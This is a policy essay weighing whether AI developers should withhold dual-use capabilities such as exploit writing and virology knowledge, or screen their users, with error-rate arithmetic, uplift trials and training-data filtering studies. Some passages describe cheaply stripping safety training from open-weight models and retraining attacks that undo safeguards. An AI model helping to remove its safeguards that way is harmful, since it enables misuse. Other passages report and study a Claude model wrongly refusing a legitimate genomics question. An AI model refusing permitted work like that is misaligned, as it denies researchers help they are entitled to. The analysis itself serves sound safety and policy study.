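# Withholding Dangerous AI Capabilities from Everyone versus Screening Who Uses Them

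## The two kinds of restriction

Some abilities of AI models, such as finding and exploiting security flaws in software or helping to design biological agents, are useful both to people who protect others and to people who want to hurt them. A developer or government worried about such an ability can withhold it from everyone, or can let people use it after checking who they are and what they ask for. Both restrictions prevent some harm but also hinder people who mean no harm.

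A penetration tester and a criminal might both ask an AI model to write a working exploit for a known flaw in a web server. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to make software do something its owner never intended, such as reveal a file of passwords. The tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems before somebody else does, needs the exploit to prove that the flaw is real and that the repair works. The criminal needs it to break in. Both can type the same request, and the same code would work for either of them.

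*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives a similar example. Both an intruder and a security professional looking for weak points might ask how best to hack a particular network. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which someone could make in order to fix the code or to break in. The same problem arises in biology. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) considers the question of which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher has good reason to want the answer, and so does someone who hopes to alter a virus so that the immune system misses it.

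Asking users for a reason is of limited use, since anyone can claim to be a penetration tester. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, concedes that Claude typically cannot verify what users say about themselves. It suggests imagining 1,000 users sending the same message and choosing the best reply to all of them, so that each answer works like a policy. Under this test, a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed probably deserves an answer, because most of the people asking are curious or careful and the information is easy to find. But Anthropic wants Claude to refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million could do harm with the result.

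### The terms

A dual-use capability is an ability of an AI model that can be used for both legitimate and seriously harmful purposes. Examples include much ordinary laboratory knowledge about viruses and the ability to write exploits.

Withholding means denying a capability to the whole public. The developer can decline to release the model, or release it without the capability, for instance by leaving certain material out of the training data. OpenAI did this on a small scale when it filtered violent and sexual images from the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2.

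Screening comes in two forms, and a company can use either without the other. Request screening means deciding from the content of a request whether to fulfil it. Applicant screening means deciding from a person's or organisation's identity, credentials or record whether to grant access. A request screen would treat the tester and the criminal alike, because it is based only on what they write. An applicant screen might distinguish them if the tester can document a job and the criminal cannot fake one.

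Tiered access gives more of a capability to users who pass stricter checks. In Wybitul's sketch for pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, but users must prove their identity to get protocols for CRISPR (a gene-editing method) and show a biosafety certificate to get an answer to the question about surface proteins.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Screening of either form works only while the developer keeps control of the model. A model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training produces and which turn an input into an output. With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls. Users reach the model over the internet through an app or an API, which lets their own software send requests.

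Because every request and answer passes through the developer's machines, the developer can place a classifier there, a program that sorts requests or answers into allowed and blocked. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, Van de Meer (2026) described encountering one during a programming session. The classifier labelled the exchange "cyber", Claude Opus 5.5 broke off its answer, and a weaker model took over. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger them.

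An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify outside the developer's control. Such models are often not fully "open source" in the programmer's sense, because many developers keep the training code and data private, but the weights are what matter for misuse. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what the host of a model can do after release: monitor usage, limit its rate, detect unusual behaviour, cut off an account, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. None of these measures works on a copy that someone else has downloaded.

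Safeguards built into a model's weights remain when someone copies them, but they are easy to remove. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion were even easier to alter, because a user could disable the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Some developers let customers retrain hosted models through an API, and researchers have removed safeguards that way too, but a host can notice the attempt and revoke access.

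A developer cannot reverse the release of a model's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. There are still good reasons to publish weights. People can adapt an open-weight model to a minority language, run it without sending private data to a company, or study it for flaws, and they don't have to spend the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model.

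Open-weight models from other developers also matter. According to the same report, the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. A company that restricts its own hosted model is therefore often restricting capabilities that will soon be available in a model people can download.

### From open release to no release

Researchers usually draw the options as a line. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, marked six levels on it, from fully closed to fully open. That line describes how a developer ships a model. Toh and Jain object that the debate about shipping runs together two decisions, how capable a system may become and who may obtain a given capability. For dual-use capabilities it makes sense to redraw the line around the capability:

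| Arrangement | Who can use the capability | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | Anyone who downloads the weights | Nothing about copies already downloaded |
| Hosted model, no screening | Anyone with an account | Can close accounts or shut the model down |
| Hosted model, request screening | Anyone whose request passes | Can also tighten or loosen the classifier |
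| Tiered access | Everyone to some extent, vetted users further | Can also move the bar for each tier |
| Vetted users only | Applicants who pass the check | Can add or remove users |
| Withholding | Nobody outside the developer | Can release the capability later, if the weights stay secret |

A developer can release a model openly while withholding one of its capabilities. For example, it can remove knowledge of dangerous viruses from a model and then publish the weights, which withholds that capability at least until someone trains the knowledge back in. The last row also assumes that the weights are secure, because a thief who copies them gets everything the developer kept to itself.

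Real systems mix these arrangements. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan against misuse, which combines training the model to refuse harmful requests, suppressing the capability where possible, monitoring use with classifiers, restricting dangerous models to vetted users, and guarding the weights against theft. They add that suppression has so far been technically elusive and might damage too many good uses to be practical.

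The distinction between withholding and screening blurs when a developer combines them. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, while vetted professionals can apply for one of three tiers of fuller access. This is screening for a tester who passes the check, but it has much the same effect as withholding for one who cannot produce the paperwork.

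### From capability to harm

A capability harms people only when someone uses it. Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain in which someone acquires the capabilities it requires and carries it out, harm follows by some route, and then society responds.

Suppose the criminal with the exploit wants to extort a hospital. The criminal also needs the hospital to be running an unpatched server, and needs a way to collect the ransom. If both are in place, the attack runs and the hospital loses its records. The police get involved afterwards, and hospital networks may face new rules. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) divides the damage into an initial harm and the further impact that results from it. This distinction is useful because a hospital with good backups can suffer the break-in and still treat its patients.

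Withholding and screening both apply before anyone has done anything wrong, which is why Anderljung and Hazell call restrictions on capabilities "often a blunt tool." Someone who intervenes later knows more, including what the model produced, what the user did with it, and whether anyone was hurt. In the United States, for example, unauthorised access to a computer network can bring up to ten years in prison. A criminal and a security tester may have sent the model identical requests, but only the criminal faces that penalty, because the tester has the network owner's permission.

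This is roughly how societies deal with most deliberate harm. They allow the sale of kitchen knives and prosecute stabbings. Anderljung and Hazell still think restrictions on capabilities are sometimes warranted, and they look for cases where the later steps work badly, the harm would be very large, or a restriction would barely affect legitimate use. They also offer a formula for weighing the misuse a restriction prevents against the legitimate use it blocks.

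Chemical weapons are Anderljung and Hazell's clearest case. In 2021 two researchers reversed the setting that steered MegaSyn, an AI system for discovering drugs, away from toxic molecules. After a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, they had a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Arresting someone who has released such a substance is a poor substitute for preventing the release. But the researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, so restricting one company's model would not have stopped someone determined to repeat their work. An attacker also needs things other than an AI model, and some of these may be easier to control. Anderljung and Hazell conclude that measures outside AI probably matter more here, such as having the firms that synthesise chemicals check their orders.

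Screening users at the start can also make the later steps work better. If users must prove who they are and the company keeps logs, the police have somewhere to begin after an attack, and some people will be deterred from attempting one. Withholding a capability creates no such record. The drawback of screening is that the record links named people to the sensitive questions they asked, and Wybitul counts surveillance and leaks among the risks of the idea.

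### Four older systems and the question

Governments and industries restricted dual-use goods long before AI models could write exploits. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points to two of these efforts, DNA screening and controls on chemical precursors, as templates for AI. Four such efforts are worth close study.

- DNA synthesis screening can teach how checks on content and on customers work together, since the main industry protocol, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes it, covers both the genetic sequence in an order and the person placing it.
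- Export controls on cryptography can teach what becomes of a capability that a government limits by nationality when the capability is software, which people can copy.
- Rules on precursor chemicals, the ingredients of weapons, explosives and illegal drugs, can teach when regulators ban a material outright and when they license it.
- Firearms licensing can teach how much a check on a person reveals about what that person will later do.

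None of the four comparisons is exact. Chemicals, guns and strands of DNA are physical objects that someone has to make and ship, so a seller who refuses an order usually keeps the item from that buyer for a while. Published model weights are more like cryptographic software.

The question for all of this evidence is which approach does less total harm for a given capability at a given time, and who bears that harm.

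The question is about one capability at a time because the answer may well differ between exploits and pathogens. The date matters because a restriction becomes less useful as the capability spreads. Defenders can prepare during the adaptation buffer, the interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Withholding an exploit-writing model may make sense while administrators patch their servers, but may make very little sense once an open-weight model can do the same job.

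Total harm has to include the harm that refusals cause. Anthropic instructs its model never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. In security work, for example, if a hospital's penetration tester cannot get an exploit, the flaw may stay open until a criminal finds another way to write one. The hospital suffers from that mistake, as it does if a screen lets the criminal through. Refusals also harm people who have nothing to do with an attack, such as a virologist in a country whose government issues no biosafety certificate that an American company would recognise.

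## Counting the errors of each approach

Choosing among open release, screening and withholding means counting how many people each approach gets wrong and working out what each mistake costs.

### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell call their formula for this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. It multiplies two numbers, a Value Ratio and a Targetedness Ratio. The Value Ratio compares the harm from all misuse of a capability with the benefit from all legitimate use of it:

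Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Harm and value here include effects on third parties. If academics lose access to a model, for example, the public never hears about the flaws they would have found in it. A ratio of harm to value above 1 means the capability does more harm than good. Anderljung and Hazell put apps like DeepNude, which made fake nude pictures of real people, in this group, and they would welcome a restriction that made such an app useless.

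The Targetedness Ratio measures how well a restriction hits misuse while sparing legitimate use:

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

A screen's detection rate is the share of misuses it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of legitimate uses it catches by mistake. An early OpenAI program for spotting AI-written text had a detection rate of 26% and a false-positive rate of 9%, a ratio of only about 2.9. A screen's effect also depends on how much being caught hurts each kind of user. If a penetration tester can rephrase a refused request and get the exploit a minute later, while a criminal gives up, the screen has hurt the criminal far more.

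In their prose, Anderljung and Hazell define the TargetednessRatio as the percentage fall in the value of use divided by the percentage fall in the harm from misuse, which inverts their equation. This must be a slip, and the equation above is the correct version. Under the prose definition, a better screen gets a lower score, yet the paper later describes restrictions that barely affect legitimate use as having a high Targetedness Ratio.

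Multiplying the Value Ratio by the Targetedness Ratio gives the harm that a restriction prevents divided by the legitimate value it destroys, so a result above 1 favours the restriction over doing nothing. Suppose 50,000 people apply to use a model that writes exploits, 50 of them are criminals, and each criminal with access does 1,000 times as much harm as a legitimate user gains in value. The Value Ratio is then almost exactly 1. A screen that completely blocks 90% of the criminals and 5% of everyone else has a Targetedness Ratio of 18. The product is also about 18, which strongly favours the screen over doing nothing.

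Withholding always has a Targetedness Ratio of 1 because it stops everybody. The case for withholding over open release therefore depends entirely on the Value Ratio, which in this example does not clearly favor either option.

### Base rates

The base rate is the share of malicious people or requests among all those a screen checks. When it is very low, even a very accurate screen will stop more innocent people than malicious ones.

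If a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and one in a million is malicious, it has 1,200 malicious users. A screen that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate users would stop 1,188 malicious users and miss 12. It would also stop about 12 million legitimate users, so only about one in 10,000 of the people it flags would be malicious.

In this example, a flagged person has only about a 0.01% chance of being malicious, even though the screening is 99% accurate. Detecting every malicious user would barely change this, since it would add just 12 people to the 12 million already flagged. For half of the flagged users to be malicious, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

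A company can send flagged users to another check instead of refusing them outright. If that check had the same error rates as the original screen, and its mistakes were independent of the screen's, about 120,000 legitimate users and 1,176 malicious ones would still be flagged, so roughly one in 100 of those flagged would be malicious. Real checks are unlikely to be so independent. If a virologist's question trips a classifier because it names a dangerous virus, it will probably worry a human reviewer for the same reason.

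It also matters whether a false-positive rate applies to people or to requests. If errors are independent and each innocent request has a 1% chance of being wrongly refused, someone who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of being refused at least once.

The screen may still be a good idea. Refusing 10,000 innocent people to stop one spammer is absurd, but refusing that many to stop someone who would have started an epidemic is probably justified. The base rate gives the number of wrongful refusals for each malicious person stopped, but the decision also depends on how much harm those refusals do and what the malicious person would have done.

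### Open release, screening or withholding

The Misuse-Use Tradeoff compares a restriction with no restriction. Writing out the value of each option helps add withholding to the comparison. Let B be the number of legitimate applicants and M the number of malicious ones. A legitimate user gains v from access, and a malicious user does harm h. The screen has detection rate s, false-positive rate f, and total running cost c.

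| Approach | Net benefit |
|---|---|
| Open release | Bv − Mh |
| Screening | (1 − f)Bv − (1 − s)Mh − c |
| Withholding | 0 |

Subtracting the open-release row from the screening row shows that screening beats open release when

sMh > fBv + c

In words, the harm that the screen stops must exceed the legitimate value that it blocks plus the cost of running it. With c at zero this is the same test as a Misuse-Use Tradeoff above 1, for a screen that stops people completely. Screening beats withholding when

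(1 − f)Bv > (1 − s)Mh + c

Here the value that gets through the screen must exceed the harm that gets through, again plus the running cost.

Of the 50,000 applicants to the exploit-writing model, 49,950 are legitimate (B) and 50 are criminals (M). If s is still 0.9, f is still 0.05 and screening costs nothing, the screen stops 45 criminals and about 2,498 legitimate applicants, or about 56 legitimate applicants per criminal. Screening is therefore better than open release if the harm from one misuse is more than about 56 times the benefit to one legitimate user. The screen admits 5 criminals and about 47,450 legitimate applicants, or 9,490 per criminal, so withholding is better than screening if the ratio of harm to benefit is above 9,490. Screening is the best choice when the ratio is between 56 and 9,490.

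That range is wide, but it shrinks quickly as detection gets worse. The table keeps the false-positive rate at 5% and gives the harm of one misuse as a multiple of one legitimate user's gain.

| Detection rate | Criminals admitted, on average | Screening beats open release above | Screening beats withholding below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5 | 50 | 94,905 |
| 90% | 5 | 56 | 9,490 |
| 70% | 15 | 71 | 3,164 |
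| 50% | 25 | 100 | 1,898 |
| 20% | 40 | 250 | 1,186 |
| 5% | 47.5 | 999 | 999 |

When detection falls from 90% to 50%, the lower limit less than doubles, but the upper limit drops by four fifths. The lower limit depends on how many criminals the screen catches, which falls from 45 to 25. The upper limit depends on how many it misses, which rises from 5 to 25. In the last row, the screen is as likely to stop a legitimate applicant as a criminal, so it is no better than choosing applicants at random, and both limits are 999, the number of legitimate applicants per criminal.

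The false-positive rate, by contrast, mainly affects the lower limit. Cutting it from 5% to 1%, with detection back at 90%, lowers that limit from 56 to 11 but raises the upper limit only to 9,890. So missed criminals matter most when a developer is deciding whether screening is safe enough to replace withholding, and wrongful refusals matter most when it is deciding whether to screen at all.

Running costs narrow the range at both ends. If checking each applicant costs a fifth of what a legitimate user gains, the limits become 278 and 7,490. Anderljung and Hazell argue that very large harms justify paying more for a better-targeted restriction, and the arithmetic supports this. If one misuse does 5,000 times as much harm as a legitimate user gains, raising detection from 90% to 95% stops two or three more criminals and is worth as much as the gains of 12,500 legitimate users.

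A lower base rate of misuse raises both ends of the range. For the chatbot with 1.2 billion users, screening beats open release only if the harm from one misuse is more than about 10,000 times the benefit to one legitimate user, and it beats withholding as long as the harm is less than about 99 million times that benefit.

### What the simple model leaves out

The sums treat every wrongful refusal as equally bad, although a screen may make more mistakes about some groups than others. They also assume a fixed set of applicants, but a screen changes who applies, and its measured error rates don't count people who never apply. Suppose half of the 50 criminals stay away because they would have to show a passport. The screen catches 90% of the rest, so only 2.5 get through on average and the upper limit doubles to about 19,000. But paperwork deters honest people too. If one legitimate applicant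 in ten also stays away, the upper limit drops back to about 17,100, and the lower limit rises from 56 to 152.

Someone refused by one model can often use another, so v and h should count only the benefit and harm beyond what the next best tool would allow. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 refused, on biosecurity grounds, to research a method for preparing patients' samples for genetic sequencing. Four open-weight models and the older Claude Opus 5 answered the same question. The molecular biologist who wrote it gave two of the open-weight answers 85% and Claude Opus 5's answer 75%. One of the two answers that scored 85% cost five cents. This was one question with one grader, but in this case a researcher lost very little from the wrongful refusal.

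It would have hindered a malicious user just as little. When a good substitute is available to everyone, h falls along with v and the screen mostly wastes people's time. The two may not fall equally, because a hospital may forbid its security staff to run an unapproved model on its network, a rule that doesn't bind criminals. Even a tool that its developer keeps private may not stay scarce, since others may be able to rebuild it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether AI agents could rebuild specialised biological models from limited published information in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), because success would undermine controls on access.

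Repeated attempts make screening less effective. A criminal who faces a 90% detection rate has a 41% chance of getting through at least once in five tries, and a 65% chance in ten, if each try is independent. Legitimate users try again too, which reduces the harm from wrongful refusals. A host can close accounts after suspicious requests, but then a legitimate user who trips the classifier twice may lose all access.

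Two studies provide some evidence on how people respond to refusals. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of simulated hacking that RAND, an American research organisation, ran for AISI. Refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI access met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study of biology questions, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

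The model works worst for harms that are enormous, very unlikely and impossible to estimate precisely. Suppose a successful biological attack would do $1 trillion of damage, access to a biology model is worth $1,000 to a legitimate user, and the other numbers are the same as in the exploit example, including 90% detection. If access raises a malicious user's chance of success by less than about one in 18 million, open release is best. If it raises the chance by more than about one in 105,000, withholding is best. Nobody can tell these two probabilities apart by examining a biology model.

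Comparing expected values also makes a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths equivalent to one certain death. Many sensible people would give up more to avoid the first than the second, and the inequalities don't account for that preference.

### Estimating the harm from one misuse

The hardest number to estimate is h. For a biological weapon, it depends on how much more a malicious person can do with an AI model than without one. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls this increase uplift. Researchers can't measure uplift on real attackers, so they have volunteers attempt harmless versions of the work.

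*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had safety training, a stocked laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions for reaching them. Together, the tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

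Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial therefore found no significant gain from AI. The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four.

But the trial was also unlikely to detect one, because almost everyone failed. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. There were signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI did better on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them kept human cells alive and growing, against 55% of the others. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the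 chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes anything from a novice being about a quarter less likely to succeed with AI to being more than two and a half times as likely.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that bad advice contributed to the poor results. A popular explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and can't get from text, and participants in both groups did rate YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But bad advice was also to blame. One task required participants to choose the right materials before doing any lab work. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with choosing correctly, and 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made the lab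 work look like the obstacle. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, which puts the success rate at 41%, a reasonable result for beginners.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. That is a good reason not to treat the trial as lasting reassurance, although in November 2026 they still described greater uplift as something future studies could find. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence.

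Trials of written and computer-based work have found much larger effects. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Since this study and the laboratory trial used models from roughly the same generation, the type of task probably explains more of the difference than the quality of the AI.

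AISI found something similar for laboratory protocols. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", but odds are not the same as probability. If 20% of people succeed without AI, multiplying their odds by 4.7 raises the figure to 54%, less than three times as many. Transformer also quotes AISI as saying that novices with an LLM can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This does not by itself contradict Hong and colleagues' result, despite appearing to, because it describes success rather than uplift. Measuring uplift would require a comparison with people working without AI.

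The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense likewise says that in controlled trials, people with modest scientific training wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had access to a leading model, but it cites no particular trial. Even with an excellent protocol, an attacker who kills the cells while carrying it out will not produce a virus.

Hacking is a useful comparison because it needs no laboratory. If a lack of manual skill were the only thing holding novices back in biology, AI should help them far more with hacking. Aguirre and colleagues' hacking trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, mostly found no significant uplift in completing whole attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the success rate of novices by 18 percentage points and that of technically trained people by 5. Almost nobody finished the harder ones,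 with or without AI. Such results go out of date quickly. The trial used models from 2025, and AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete by itself was doubling about every eight months or faster. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by someone who helped run the laboratory trial, suggests repeating such trials every six months and says nobody yet knows whether they overstate or understate real-world effects.

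Expert judgement is a poor substitute. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the laboratory trial. The median guess across all 77 was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. The virologists guessed 40%.

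The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. When Parry and colleagues later asked them to imagine a new trial in which AI multiplied novices' success by five, the median rose only to 0.7%, so they didn't expect harm to grow in proportion to laboratory skill. In the original survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. That spread is wider than the whole range in which screening was the best choice for the exploit-writing model with 90% detection, which ran from 56 to 9,490, a factor of about 170.

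## Withholding an AI capability from everyone

The calculations above assume that withholding is complete and permanent. In practice, a developer can try to withhold a capability by keeping dangerous material out of a model's training data, confining what the model learns from that material to a part the developer can later delete, or keeping the whole model to itself. None of these methods withholds the capability completely, and none helps much once another developer publishes a model with the same capability.

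### Filtering the training data

A language model gains most of its factual knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training, when it learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of documents. Developers usually add safeguards afterwards by teaching the model to refuse certain requests. But the knowledge stays in the weights, which is why researchers could undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat so cheaply. With filtering, the developer removes dangerous documents from the collection before pretraining and trains the model from scratch on the rest, so that an attacker has no dangerous knowledge to recover.

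*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers, from AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, trained several copies, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and varied the filtering.

Their filter had two stages. An AI model compiled a list of telltale words from 24,453 documents on risky biology, and a program searched the new models' training data for those words. Any document with at least two of them went to a small classifier, which separated text about dangerous biology from text that only mentioned pathogens. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so it used less than 1% as much computation as the training itself. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, about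 8% of documents in the main part of training and 9% in the final part. Using the classifier in the final part reduced the share removed there to 5%, because it classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio to test what knowledge the filtered models lacked. It is a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which a model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

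The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, and they kept most of their knowledge of school and college biology. But O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genomics out of these tests because both overlap with the material they had removed. The results therefore show little loss only outside the removed subject, and a vaccine researcher would presumably find the filtered models less useful.

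The researchers then attacked their own models by retraining them on the same documents that had supplied the word list. Each step of retraining adjusts a model's weights using a small batch of text. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps, but the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The researchers also retrained models on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a company might when adapting a model to its own purposes. The filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not change, but the same retraining quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on dangerous topics.

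This is less protection than it sounds. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good text to train on. The WMDP tests and documents, which are only a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to make.

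Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using knowledge that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions, each of which a non-expert could easily answer after reading the abstract of a particular biology paper. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. A model that can search the web could find such papers itself. O'Brien and colleagues correctly reply that a person could run the same search without the model, but in Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI did far better than novices with only the internet. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using supplied text, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the text.

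Anthropic ran a similar experiment that covered chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons as well as biological ones. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering cut harmful knowledge by 33%, with no significant loss in prose, code or general knowledge. The 33% is the drop in the model's margin over guessing, which gets 25% on the test. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%, so filtering removed 2.9 points of an 8.7-point margin. Neither model had much harmful knowledge, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether retraining would bring back what was removed.

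Their experiment also shows that testing a filter in advance can be misleading. A classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate one they tried on artificial sample documents. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the harmful questions than a model trained with no filter.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much filtering the leading companies do. OpenAI has written that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for an open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025). But Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told the magazine that AI companies "don't really tell you anything." O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, finds the two positive studies hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI.

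Filtering training data probably suits biology better than hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, and not for general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can learn from almost any part of the data. Writing exploits draws heavily on ordinary programming, though it doesn't fit neatly into either category. A model that can repair a flaw in code has much of the knowledge needed to exploit one, and no developer is going to remove programming from the training data.

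### Biosecurity Data Levels

If a shortage of data is what stops people from training dangerous knowledge back into a model, someone has to keep that data scarce. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs).

| Level | Typical data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Open to everyone |
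| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Measurements of which species an animal virus can infect | Users with an accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | Measurements of how human viruses spread, cause disease or evade immunity | Approval for each use, in a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening in advance, in a secure computing environment |

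In a secure environment of this kind, researchers send in their programs to run on the data and never download the data. The host checks the results before releasing them, and can refuse to release the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous material.

Some evidence suggests that leaving data out of training can limit what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model that reads and writes genetic sequences, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people), and the model was poor at predictions about human viruses. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors then retrained it on human viruses. It became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and which variants of the covid virus would escape immunity. Anyone with the sequences could therefore at least partly reverse the exclusion.

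The proposal's main weakness is that it covers only newly created data, and those sequences are already public. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the most dangerous abilities will require laboratory measurements of what particular mutations do, and that many of those measurements don't exist yet. They concede that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models can learn the other dangerous abilities from sequences too, the upper levels will protect much less.

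The proposal would also make honest virologists wait for data. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide on a request, and their decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board with guaranteed deadlines, a right of appeal and no restrictions on data about a major ongoing outbreak. In effect, they would withhold a capability from AI users by screening the scientists who request data.

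### Removable modules

Filtering produces one model with a fixed gap in its knowledge. A developer that wants one version for the public and another for a biosecurity laboratory has to train two models, which would be prohibitively expensive for a leading system. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a way to avoid training two models, called Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM). AE Studio did the research in collaboration with Anthropic.

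GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer of the network and divides them into modules, one for each sensitive subject. Training on ordinary text works in the usual way. When the model trains on a virology paper, it still uses its general weights to predict the next word, but only the weights in the virology module change. What the model learns about viruses therefore collects in that module. After training, the developer can keep the module or delete it along with the knowledge it holds.

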